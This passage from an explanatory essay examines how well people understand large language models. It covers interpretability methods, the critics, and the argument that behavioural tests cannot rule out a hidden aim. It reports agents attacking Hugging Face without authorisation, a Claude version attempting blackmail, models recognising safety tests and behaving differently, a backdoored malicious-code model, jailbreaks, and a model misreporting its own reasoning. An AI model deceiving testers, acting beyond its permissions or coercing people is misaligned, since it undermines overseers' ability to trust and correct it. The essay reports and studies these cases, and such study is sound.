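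These trends make a widening gap plausible, but they track what AI systems do rather than what people understand. TechRadar's summary says that human understanding of AI "is shrinking", but the gap can widen even while understanding grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers can explain 30 of the 1,000 mechanisms in one model and, two years later, 300 of the 100,000 in its successor. They can explain ten times as many mechanisms, but the share they can explain has fallen from 3% to 0.3%. Amodei describes something like this when he writes of a race between interpretability and model intelligence in which both are moving forward.

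### Why researchers compare the work to biology

Some researchers trying to understand AI systems say that their work resembles biology more than computer science. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Futurism quotes, that it is "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics. TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* describes a small but growing group taking this approach.

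The comparison with biology is mostly about method. Since researchers cannot read a network's weights as they would read a programmer's code, they study the network as a physiologist studies an unfamiliar organ. They record what is active while the model performs a task, guess what a part does, and then interfere with that part to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Anthropic's researchers, for example, strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. AI researchers have a great advantage over biologists because data are much easier to collect from an artificial network than from a living brain.

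Whether this is a paradigm shift depends on the field. It changes what counts as an explanation for computer scientists, who used to be able to explain a program by its specification and now need experiments. Amodei also reports "substantial cultural resistance" to the work in parts of academia, as Kuhn would lead us to expect, although Amodei's only example is one rejected conference workshop. But the new methods are already familiar in neuroscience. A shift in Kuhn's sense would also require the anomaly to persist as tools improve, and Amodei says that the tools are starting to work. The comparison with biology is rather encouraging, since biologists have learned a great deal about organisms that nobody designed.

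### Is this ignorance unprecedented?

Amodei writes that the lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The best-known reply is older than his essay. In December 2017 the AI researcher Ali Rahimi told a large machine-learning conference that the field had become a kind of alchemy, relying on methods that worked for reasons nobody could explain. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, responded the next day, as Synced (2017) reported. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The steam engine preceded thermodynamics, the telescope preceded optics and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who helped to found its theory.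 (Olah's aeroplane, which people understand completely, is therefore a fairly late model.)

The history supports LeCun. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) recounts how the laws of thermodynamics emerged only after a long and confused period of engine building that began in the eighteenth century. People likewise built ships for millennia before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion in the nineteenth. In VentureBeat, the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert objected to the comparison, saying that such engineers built on natural science and so understood the underlying mechanisms. This is true of a modern dam, but the early steam engine came before the science that explained it.

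A better objection is that Watt and Amodei lack different kinds of knowledge. Watt knew every cylinder and valve in his engine and what each was for, but he lacked a general theory of how much work heat can do. Rahimi also complained about a missing theory, so LeCun's examples answer him well. Amodei complains that he does not know what the parts of the machine are, and the steam engine is not a precedent for that kind of ignorance.

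Medicine provides closer precedents. William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in 1846, but scientists still do not completely understand how general anaesthetics work (Zhou, 2023, *Neural circuits underlying general anesthetics mediated consciousness changes*). The drugs act on many molecular targets, and it is unclear which matter most (*Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*). According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the US Food and Drug Administration does not require a company to know a drug's mechanism if the drug is safe and has some efficacy. The mechanism of metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s, is still unclear. Mechanisms can also be unknown for products that people grow, such as cell therapies. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* (Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues, 2024) examined the documents for the 27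 cell therapies that the agency had approved by February 2024. For four of them, including treatments for prostate cancer and melanoma, the documents state that the mechanism is unknown.

Amodei's claim is too strong as he states it, because people have used technologies for generations without knowing how they work. He partly concedes this in a footnote, which lists economies, snowflakes and human brain development among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. Axios makes a similar mistake when it says that no industry has ever set up whole divisions to understand its own creations. Working out how compounds act is a central part of drug research.

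A narrower claim still holds, which is that language models are poorly understood in ways that drugs are not. Chemists know an anaesthetic's molecule, and most of what they don't understand is in the patient's brain, which nobody manufactured, whereas what AI developers don't understand is in the product itself. A drug also has a few approved uses, and a trial can test it on patients like those who will take it, while people use a language model for almost anything. Ether has stayed the same since 1846, but companies replace their models every few months. Finally, a model may be able to detect that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. This last difference matters most to people who think that this lack of understanding could lead to disaster.

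### From opacity to catastrophe

Amodei thinks that many of the risks of AI are ultimately consequences of opacity. The argument about hidden aims runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a model for its behaviour, whatever internal mechanism produces that behaviour.
2. A model that shares its developers' aims will behave well in tests. So will a model with a different aim, if behaving well for now helps it to achieve that aim later.
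3. Developers cannot yet read the mechanism well enough to tell which of these models they have.
4. Therefore good behaviour in tests does not rule out a hidden aim.
5. A sufficiently capable system with a hidden aim could cause a catastrophe once people depended on it.

Amodei says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but it would be foolish to rely on it.

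How little the tests reveal depends on how good the deception is. Suppose developers think there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model without one passes every test. If a deceptive model also passes every test, then 500 passes leave the probability exactly where it was:

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01

But if a deceptive model reveals its deception in one test out of a hundred, its chance of passing all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, assuming the tests are independent. If it passes them all, the probability that it has a hidden aim falls to roughly 1 in 15,000. Behavioural tests are therefore quite good at catching a careless deceiver but cannot catch a perfect one. Understanding the model's internal mechanism would help in both cases. Amodei wants to keep this understanding as an independent check, so he advises companies to be very hesitant about training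 models on what interpretability tools find, because that might teach a model to hide its deception from the tools as well.

The argument shows that tests do not rule out a hidden aim, but not that any model has one. Amodei wrote in 2025 that there was no solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world settings, only experiments in which researchers had induced models to deceive in somewhat artificial ways. He attributes this partly to opacity, because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. That is reasonable, but it means the lack of evidence counts for little on either side, and Amodei says he can sympathise both with people who find the argument compelling and with those who find it laughable. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents can take serious, unauthorised actions outside a test environment, but the agent's notes quoted by Axios describe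 an attempt to complete an assigned task and do not suggest a hidden aim.

Opacity could also contribute to a catastrophe even if a model has no hidden aim. Companies try to stop their models from helping anyone make biological or cyber weapons, but users find "jailbreaks", ways of tricking a model into answering anyway. Amodei says developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, because they cannot see what dangerous knowledge a model has or what would make the model reveal it.

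### Whether people can catch up

Amodei said in 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, "a true 'MRI for AI'", within five to ten years, so he was not claiming that the systems are beyond human comprehension. Anthropic set a more ambitious goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei worried that the tools would not be ready in time, because he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He proposed more research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He hoped the export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability research. Even a two-year lead would be too short if the diagnostic tools took five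 years and the powerful systems only two.

The tools for understanding models still lagged behind the models in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that month that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and that researchers would need new techniques to keep up, Axios reported. Another approach is to design models that are easier to understand. In Chicago Booth, the statistician Bryon Aragam says that developers can build a network as big and deep as they like and still have interpretability "baked in from the beginning".

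Horvitz and West think people need to understand AI systems well enough to oversee them and catch risks early, but don't need to understand every parameter. They suggest that AI systems that help develop other systems should produce explanations people can examine, that researchers should encourage agents to communicate in ways people can follow, and that tests should look more like real use. They also warn that people may gradually "lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", in which case a system could remain opaque even after the tools to understand it existed.

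## The case that AI's mystery is exaggerated

Critics who think AI's mystery is exaggerated make several arguments. Some say that developers already know everything that matters about a model because they know its architecture, training rule and data. Others say that institutions can manage AI without fully understanding it, that talk of mystery helps companies avoid responsibility, or that it expresses a fear of knowledge itself. Only the first argument contradicts Hinton and Amodei about the mechanism, since someone could make any of the others and still agree that nobody can read a trained network.

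### The training rule and the program it produces

One of the bluntest versions of this argument is *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an opinion article that The Indian Express published in 2026 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It describes language models as "statistical pattern generators without sophisticated internal reasoning" and objects even to words such as "agents" and "messages". It borrows the phrase "stochastic parrots", which the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues applied in 2021 to systems that reproduce likely patterns from their training data.

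These critics are right that a language model contains no unknown physics. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, neither of them an AI enthusiast, say that there is "no mystery to the math". But they add that many details of how the models work remain opaque, and that some of a model's internal representations may not correspond to any human concept.

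Both statements can be true because a training rule specifies how the weights change, not what the networks will end up doing. Suppose a developer trains two networks on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The networks have the same architecture but start from different random weights. One might memorize the 10,000 answers, while the other might learn to add digit by digit and carry. Both would get every training example right. The developer knows the architecture, the rule and all the data, but she does not know which method each network learned. To find out, she would have to look inside the networks or test them on a sum outside the training data, such as 347 + 585.

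The rule is also too general to explain much. Developers can use almost the same one to train a network that forecasts the weather and one that writes sonnets, so it can't explain how the two differ. The training data can, but "knowing the data" mostly means having a copy of it. If a model's training text contained ten trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 76,000 years to finish it. Even then, she wouldn't necessarily know what the model had learned from it.

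"It only predicts the next word" has the same weakness, because it describes the model's task, not its method. Similarly, "It forecasts tomorrow's weather" is true of both a physicist's simulation and a farmer's guess, though they use very different methods.

An essay in Prospect notes that large AI systems "are not programmed in the traditional sense" and gives an example of how hard their behaviour can be to explain. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on other subjects. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suspected that an engineer had made a mistake. Another possibility was that Grok had given her a plausible but false explanation of its own behaviour. Knowing that Grok generates statistical patterns does not help to decide between these possibilities, although xAI's engineers could at least check what they had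 changed.

Some defenders of the parrot comparison accept that the systems are opaque. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) maintains that the comparison still holds but calls the newer systems "more complex and even more inscrutable". The researcher Nick Cammarata maintains that people can read trained networks. That would be a stronger argument that the mystery is exaggerated, but it depends on what researchers find inside the networks.

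### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that does not depend on knowing how AI works internally. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies enormously but which nobody treats as a separate species. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They also argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a later guide on their website, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they doubted it would show that they were offering an alternative to the view of AI as exceptional among technologies.

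They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt the products. They are optimistic partly because they expect the economic and social effects to take decades, which would give institutions a chance to learn from mistakes. A hospital, for example, could try a diagnostic program on a few patients, compare its answers with those of doctors and withdraw it if it did badly. Staff could predict and check the program's behaviour without knowing what any of its weights did.

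*Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), an essay in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, collects some objections to the word "normal". Ethan Zuckerman, who is otherwise sympathetic, worries that the word implies that AI systems behave in understandable ways, as earlier technologies did. The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks AI is neither snake oil nor normal technology.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that control is sufficient without alignment. Alignment means changing a model so that it is less likely to do harm, while control means placing safeguards around it. Control is attractive when a model is opaque, because safeguards can work even if no one understands the model. But whoever designs the safeguards has to anticipate the ways around them, and a more capable system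 may find one that the designer missed.

The incidents of 2026 have somewhat changed Narayanan and Kapoor's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology that September, they say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still think known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they now say that control is "not a solved problem" and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it. In 2025 they had written that control would not require technical breakthroughs. They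 now call for research into better methods, which does not quite contradict their earlier position but is considerably more cautious.

They think the incidents support their view that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for people to respond. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and the public found out while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. This is reasonable evidence about those agents but weaker evidence about agents in general, because nobody can count the incidents that went unnoticed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, draws a nearly opposite lesson. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, she says that future groups of agents could cover their tracks better, and that we may not get another warning this clear before it is too late.

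### AI as a social technology

Farrell and Shalizi prefer to compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, a view they developed with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large model is a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that thinking of it primarily as an intelligent agent is a mistake. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

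Social technologies have always been hard to understand. The price of bread reflects a huge number of decisions by farmers, millers and shippers, and a shopper can use it without knowing about any of them. Over time people developed institutions to limit the harm from such systems, including libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. If the comparison with AI is right, people already have some experience of living with technology that nobody fully understands.

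The same writers acknowledge, however, that the experience has been mixed. Before 2008, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building. Farrell and Shalizi describe how merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with worse so that the mixture barely qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and whose unfairness was hard to explain. So people can run a system that most of them don't understand, but they may run it badly, and those who do understand it may profit at everyone else's expense.

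The claim that models are not agents has also become harder to defend. In 2025 the four writers said that language models were no more like intelligent agents than "library card catalogs or the Web", and that making the models bigger would not change this. After the attack on Hugging Face and the mathematical results of 2026, Farrell and Shalizi's *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* still rejected talk of "machine gods" but called AI agents "far more than stochastic parrots". Gopnik and Evans did not co-write that essay, so it is not evidence that they have changed their minds.

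The essay compares agents to the Yugoslav singers whom the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in the 1930s. They could perform epics lasting many hours without memorising them, because they built each performance from stock characters, phrases and situations. Farrell and Shalizi think a language model does something similar with almost everything people have written and digitised. An agent is a model that can also send commands to other programs and add the results to its text. It can therefore continue a story about a hacker in which the hacking works, or combine known mathematical ideas until a proof-checking program accepts the result.

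This theory helps explain some strange behaviour. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent apparently paused after realising what it was taking part in. It rejoined when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which Farrell and Shalizi interpret as a switch to a different story. They also cite Anthropic's conclusion that a version of Claude tried to blackmail people because of internet text that portrays AI as evil. But these explanations came afterwards. Knowing that a model has absorbed all kinds of stories does not let anyone predict which one it will continue next, or explain what happens among the weights when it switches. Farrell and Shalizi do not seem very reassured by their theory, since they end by suggesting that we "begin praying to the gods that we survive".

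### Whom the mystery serves

Other critics focus on how talk of mystery benefits the companies. In 2020 Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, who study the social effects of technology, introduced the phrase "enchanted determinism" for descriptions of deep learning as both magical and accurate. In these descriptions, science cannot explain the systems, yet they can reliably detect things such as a person's emotions or character. Campolo and Crawford argue that this gives the makers power without responsibility. For example, an employer could reject an applicant because a system rated her unsuitable, then claim that nobody can explain the rating.

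In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend the criticism to people who warn about AI. They treat enthusiasts and "doomers" as part of the same hype, because both assume the technology is immensely powerful.

Critics have not softened this view in response to the events of 2026. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'Superintelligence' Near?"), argue that the phrase "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They say that the hacking incidents were fundamentally security failures and that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink", using Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* accuses technology companies of cultivating a myth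 of brilliant men whose creations are beyond most people's comprehension.

These writers may be right about the companies' motives, but a claim can suit a company and still be true. If a firm that sells bottled water announces that the town's tap water is unsafe, the townspeople have good reason not to take its word for it, but no reason to conclude that the water is safe. The sensible response is to test it. Similarly, whether Anthropic's researchers can read Claude's weights depends on what they can do with the weights, not on who benefits from the answer. Arguments from motive can also be made for either side. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that people cite the developers' own alarm both as proof that the danger is serious and as proof that the companies want an excuse to slow their spending. On the other side, *AI is not normal technology* attributes the continued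 popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true.

It is also doubtful that alarm has been good for the companies overall. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) replies to people on the Left who dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", or exaggeration that benefits the industry. He reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime. The Contrarian's writer, who thinks the alarm is convenient for the industry, admits that it has led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation.

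The point about security is stronger, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with it. But poor security explains only how the agents were able to do what they did, not why they did it. OpenAI could have been negligent and also unable to predict what its agents would do.

Opacity is a poor excuse for the harm an AI system causes. In many countries, a person who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes even if he took every precaution, and not understanding the animal is no defence. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. A critic can therefore accept that models are opaque and still hold companies responsible for them, and can add that releasing something its makers do not understand makes matters worse. The same argument applies if a model is a "creature", as Clark calls it, because owners can be held responsible for what their creatures do.

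### The shoggoth and the fear of knowledge

In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. One represented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The other wore a small smiley-face mask and represented the same model after further training on human ratings. The joke was that this training makes a model polite but leaves what lies underneath just as strange. According to an essay on the website Human Progress, Tetraspace also had in mind that Lovecraft's most powerful beings are dangerous through indifference to people rather than hatred.

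The essay argues that the image reflects a deeper pessimism. Lovecraft's stories are mostly about discoveries that people should never have made. One of his narrators says that we live on "a placid island of ignorance" and were not meant to travel far from it. The essay attributes the same attitude to Yudkowsky, who wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence and to be willing to destroy illegal data centres.

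But Lovecraft's characters suffer because they learn too much, whereas most people who worry about opaque AI think developers don't yet know enough about it. Amodei and Olah want more research into how models work. Even Yudkowsky argues that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people. His ban would certainly stop some research, which is a real drawback, but he wants it because people don't understand a particular machine. The claim in the drawing, that training on human ratings changes a model's manner more than its workings, could also be true or false whatever Lovecraft thought about science.

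A more general argument uses an image from Bostrom, who compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. Deutsch replies that every white ball reduces the number of black ones left, because knowledge protects people from other dangers. In an invented example, if each draw carries a constant risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of drawing a black ball within 1,000 draws is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the draws continue. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 but falls by 1% after every draw, the chance of *ever* drawing one is just under 10%. Even if Deutsch is right about knowledge in general, people could still do well to postpone one particular draw until they understood it better.

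Farrell gives the monster a different meaning, quoting an earlier essay in which he and Shalizi wrote that people have "lived among shoggoths for centuries" in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy. In his view, a language model is a shoggoth because it represents a body of human writing too vast for anyone to take in. The comparison makes AI's strangeness less novel, but it doesn't make AI easier to understand. It also hides a difference between a market and a neural network. An economist puzzled by the price of bread can ask a baker why he raised it, and the baker will probably know, but researchers can't question the parts of a network this way.

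## How much researchers can read inside a neural network

Researchers can record all the activity in a neural network, repeat a run exactly, and change one number to see what difference it makes. In mechanistic interpretability, they use this access to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned and describe them in terms that people can follow. The results are the best evidence on whether anyone can understand how a language model works.

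### Neurons, superposition and features

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. Between them are layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and outputs a number called its activation. The simplest way to study a neuron is to feed in a lot of text, find the passages that activate it most, and look for what they have in common. If they all mention dogs, the neuron presumably has something to do with dogs.

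The things a single neuron responds to often have nothing obvious in common. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic* and have usually explained them by *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

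The same post gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. One way to do this is to treat the two activations as coordinates on a map and give each concept its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. The network tests for a concept by measuring how far the activations reach in its direction. Suppose "dog" lies at 0 degrees, "apple" at 72 and "heart" at 144. If only "dog" is active, with strength 1, then "dog" scores 1 and "apple" scores cos 72° ≈ 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. But if "dog" and "heart" are both active at that strength, each scores 1 + cos 144° ≈ 0.19, while "apple" scores 2 × cos 72° ≈ 0.62, so the network would detect an apple and miss the dog and the heart. Superposition therefore works well only if concepts that share neurons rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons, there is room for a vast number of directions that barely interfere.

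A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo this packing. It is a second, simpler network, which researchers train on activations they have recorded from the first. If *x* is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder turns it into a much longer list *f* and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this quantity small:

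‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises using many entries of *f* at once. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. Because most entries have to stay at zero, the autoencoder does best by finding patterns that tend to occur as units. These patterns are the features mentioned in earlier sections, and many match something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researcher also chooses how many features to look for, so the resulting list depends partly on how the autoencoder was set up.

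### Tracing a circuit

Features show what a network represents but not what it does with it. In March 2025 Anthropic published a way of linking them into *circuits*, meaning groups of features that work together to produce an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Train a *transcoder*. An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts what a layer of neurons will put out from what goes into it, again using features that are mostly zero.
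2. Run the model on one prompt, record which features are active, and add a correction for everything the transcoder gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the output. Each contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection.
4. Discard whatever contributed little, and group similar features by hand.
5. Change some of the features in the original model, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

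The diagram for even a short prompt can contain millions of connections. Discarding the weak ones typically removes nine-tenths of the features and only a fifth of the behaviour the diagram explains, but the smaller diagram may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

The last step is essential because the transcoder might reach the right answer differently from the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", which it could have memorised from a similar sentence. The diagram suggested that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas"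 features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the diagram also showed a shortcut that bypassed it.

Another experiment bears on the objection that a language model "only predicts the next word". When the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and suppressing them there changed how the line ended. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could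 Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some plans.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

An earlier example imagined two networks, one that memorised every sum of two numbers below 100 and another that learned to carry digits. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it did neither. The model worked along parallel paths:

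- On one path, features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 activated features for a sum somewhere around 92.
- On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The two paths give the answer only in combination. If the rough path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, the only one that ends in 5 is 95. The method needs no separate step for carrying the 1, because the rough sum already includes it. It also needs much less memory than a full table of answers, because there are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100 but only 100 ordered pairs of last digits. The researchers found the same features active in other kinds of text, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to answer arithmetic questions.

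When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, plausibly suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them during training. Anyone who relied on the model's explanation would have misunderstood how it did the sum, though this example doesn't show how common such unfaithful explanations are.

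The network's real method for two-digit addition is unfamiliar, but a ten-year-old could learn it in a few minutes. This matters for the claim that machine minds are alien, because a computation can look like noise until someone finds the right units of analysis, and then turn out to be quite simple. However, people already understand two-digit addition completely, so it is a fairly easy test of whether researchers can read a network.

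### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that their published examples are successes, chosen partly because their tools could handle them, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Nobody can interpret the correction in step 2, and the diagrams show what information moved between positions in the text but not why the attention layers moved it.

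The work is also slow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that it took a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. If 30 words took three hours and the effort grew in proportion to length, 10,000 words would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. The effort probably grows faster than that, since each word can depend on all the earlier ones. At this rate, people could investigate a particular suspicious answer but could not follow a model's work as it happened.

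### Google DeepMind's negative results

Some researchers in the field have found sparse autoencoders disappointing. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on some kinds of prompt and tested them on others, because a useful detector has to recognise new kinds of attack. They compared these detectors with a *linear probe*, which learns a weighted sum of the raw activations instead of using features. The probe did better and took little compute, and the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Over the same year the team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more modest projects that it could judge by their practical use.

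A broader comparison had the same result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose conditions in which they expected human-like features to help, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. Simple statistical methods still performed better on average across their datasets. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared when they tried hard to find a good alternative. Their conclusion is more credible because they had wanted the autoencoders to do better.

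Researchers also risk finding meaning where there is none. A sparse autoencoder can produce features that look interpretable even from a network with random weights, because the input text has its own structure. The usual summary scores often don't distinguish these features from ones the network learned.

These results count against autoencoders more than against the idea that networks are readable. If a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, can reveal harmful intent, then the network contains that information in a simple form. A probe can be useful without explaining how the model uses the information, but it finds only what someone has trained it to find. DeepMind did not abandon autoencoders entirely. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, lists a later collection called Gemma Scope 2, which the company's researchers built for its Gemma 3 models.

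### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic's next large study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), used a different method, which looks for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. The state at one position in a middle layer is a list of numbers, *h*. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in *h* would alter the final layer, at that position and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand passages to remove effects peculiar to any one of them. The average is a matrix, *J*. Multiplying *h* by *J*, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring ones are those the state tends to make the model say, now or later.

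In one test of the tool, called the Jacobian lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the question nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the researchers suppressed the states that the lens can read, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. So these states seem to contribute to the model's reasoning, not just reflect it.

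The study is also relevant to Amodei's argument that tests cannot rule out a hidden aim. During some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing the internal states that corresponded to those words sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Anthropic, which wants to detect most problems by 2027, could use such a tool without understanding every computation. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with the malicious model, and a fault that nobody suspected would be harder to find.

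Outsiders have examined the work to some extent. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a "global workspace" in the brain that inspired the study. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they questioned one of the researchers over several rounds and that the study changed partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result does not settle whether Claude has experiences.

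In its basic form, the lens can show only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary. If a model used a concept for which people have no word, the lens might show a few loosely related words or nothing at all. Its readable output is therefore weak evidence that all of a model's concepts are human ones. Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens can read, and that readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

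### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already orderly

In his essay of 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argues that people can read most neurons directly, without a second network to untangle them. He thinks much of the field has been trying to solve a problem that hardly exists. He had earlier helped to spread the opposite view. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* recounts that he co-wrote influential 2020 research on the circuits of image-recognition networks.

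His main example is the cat-and-car neuron. He looked again for a single thing it might be detecting and decided that it was a V shape. A cat's pointed face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The idea also seems to predict how the neuron responds to other images. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A revision of the essay later that month clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

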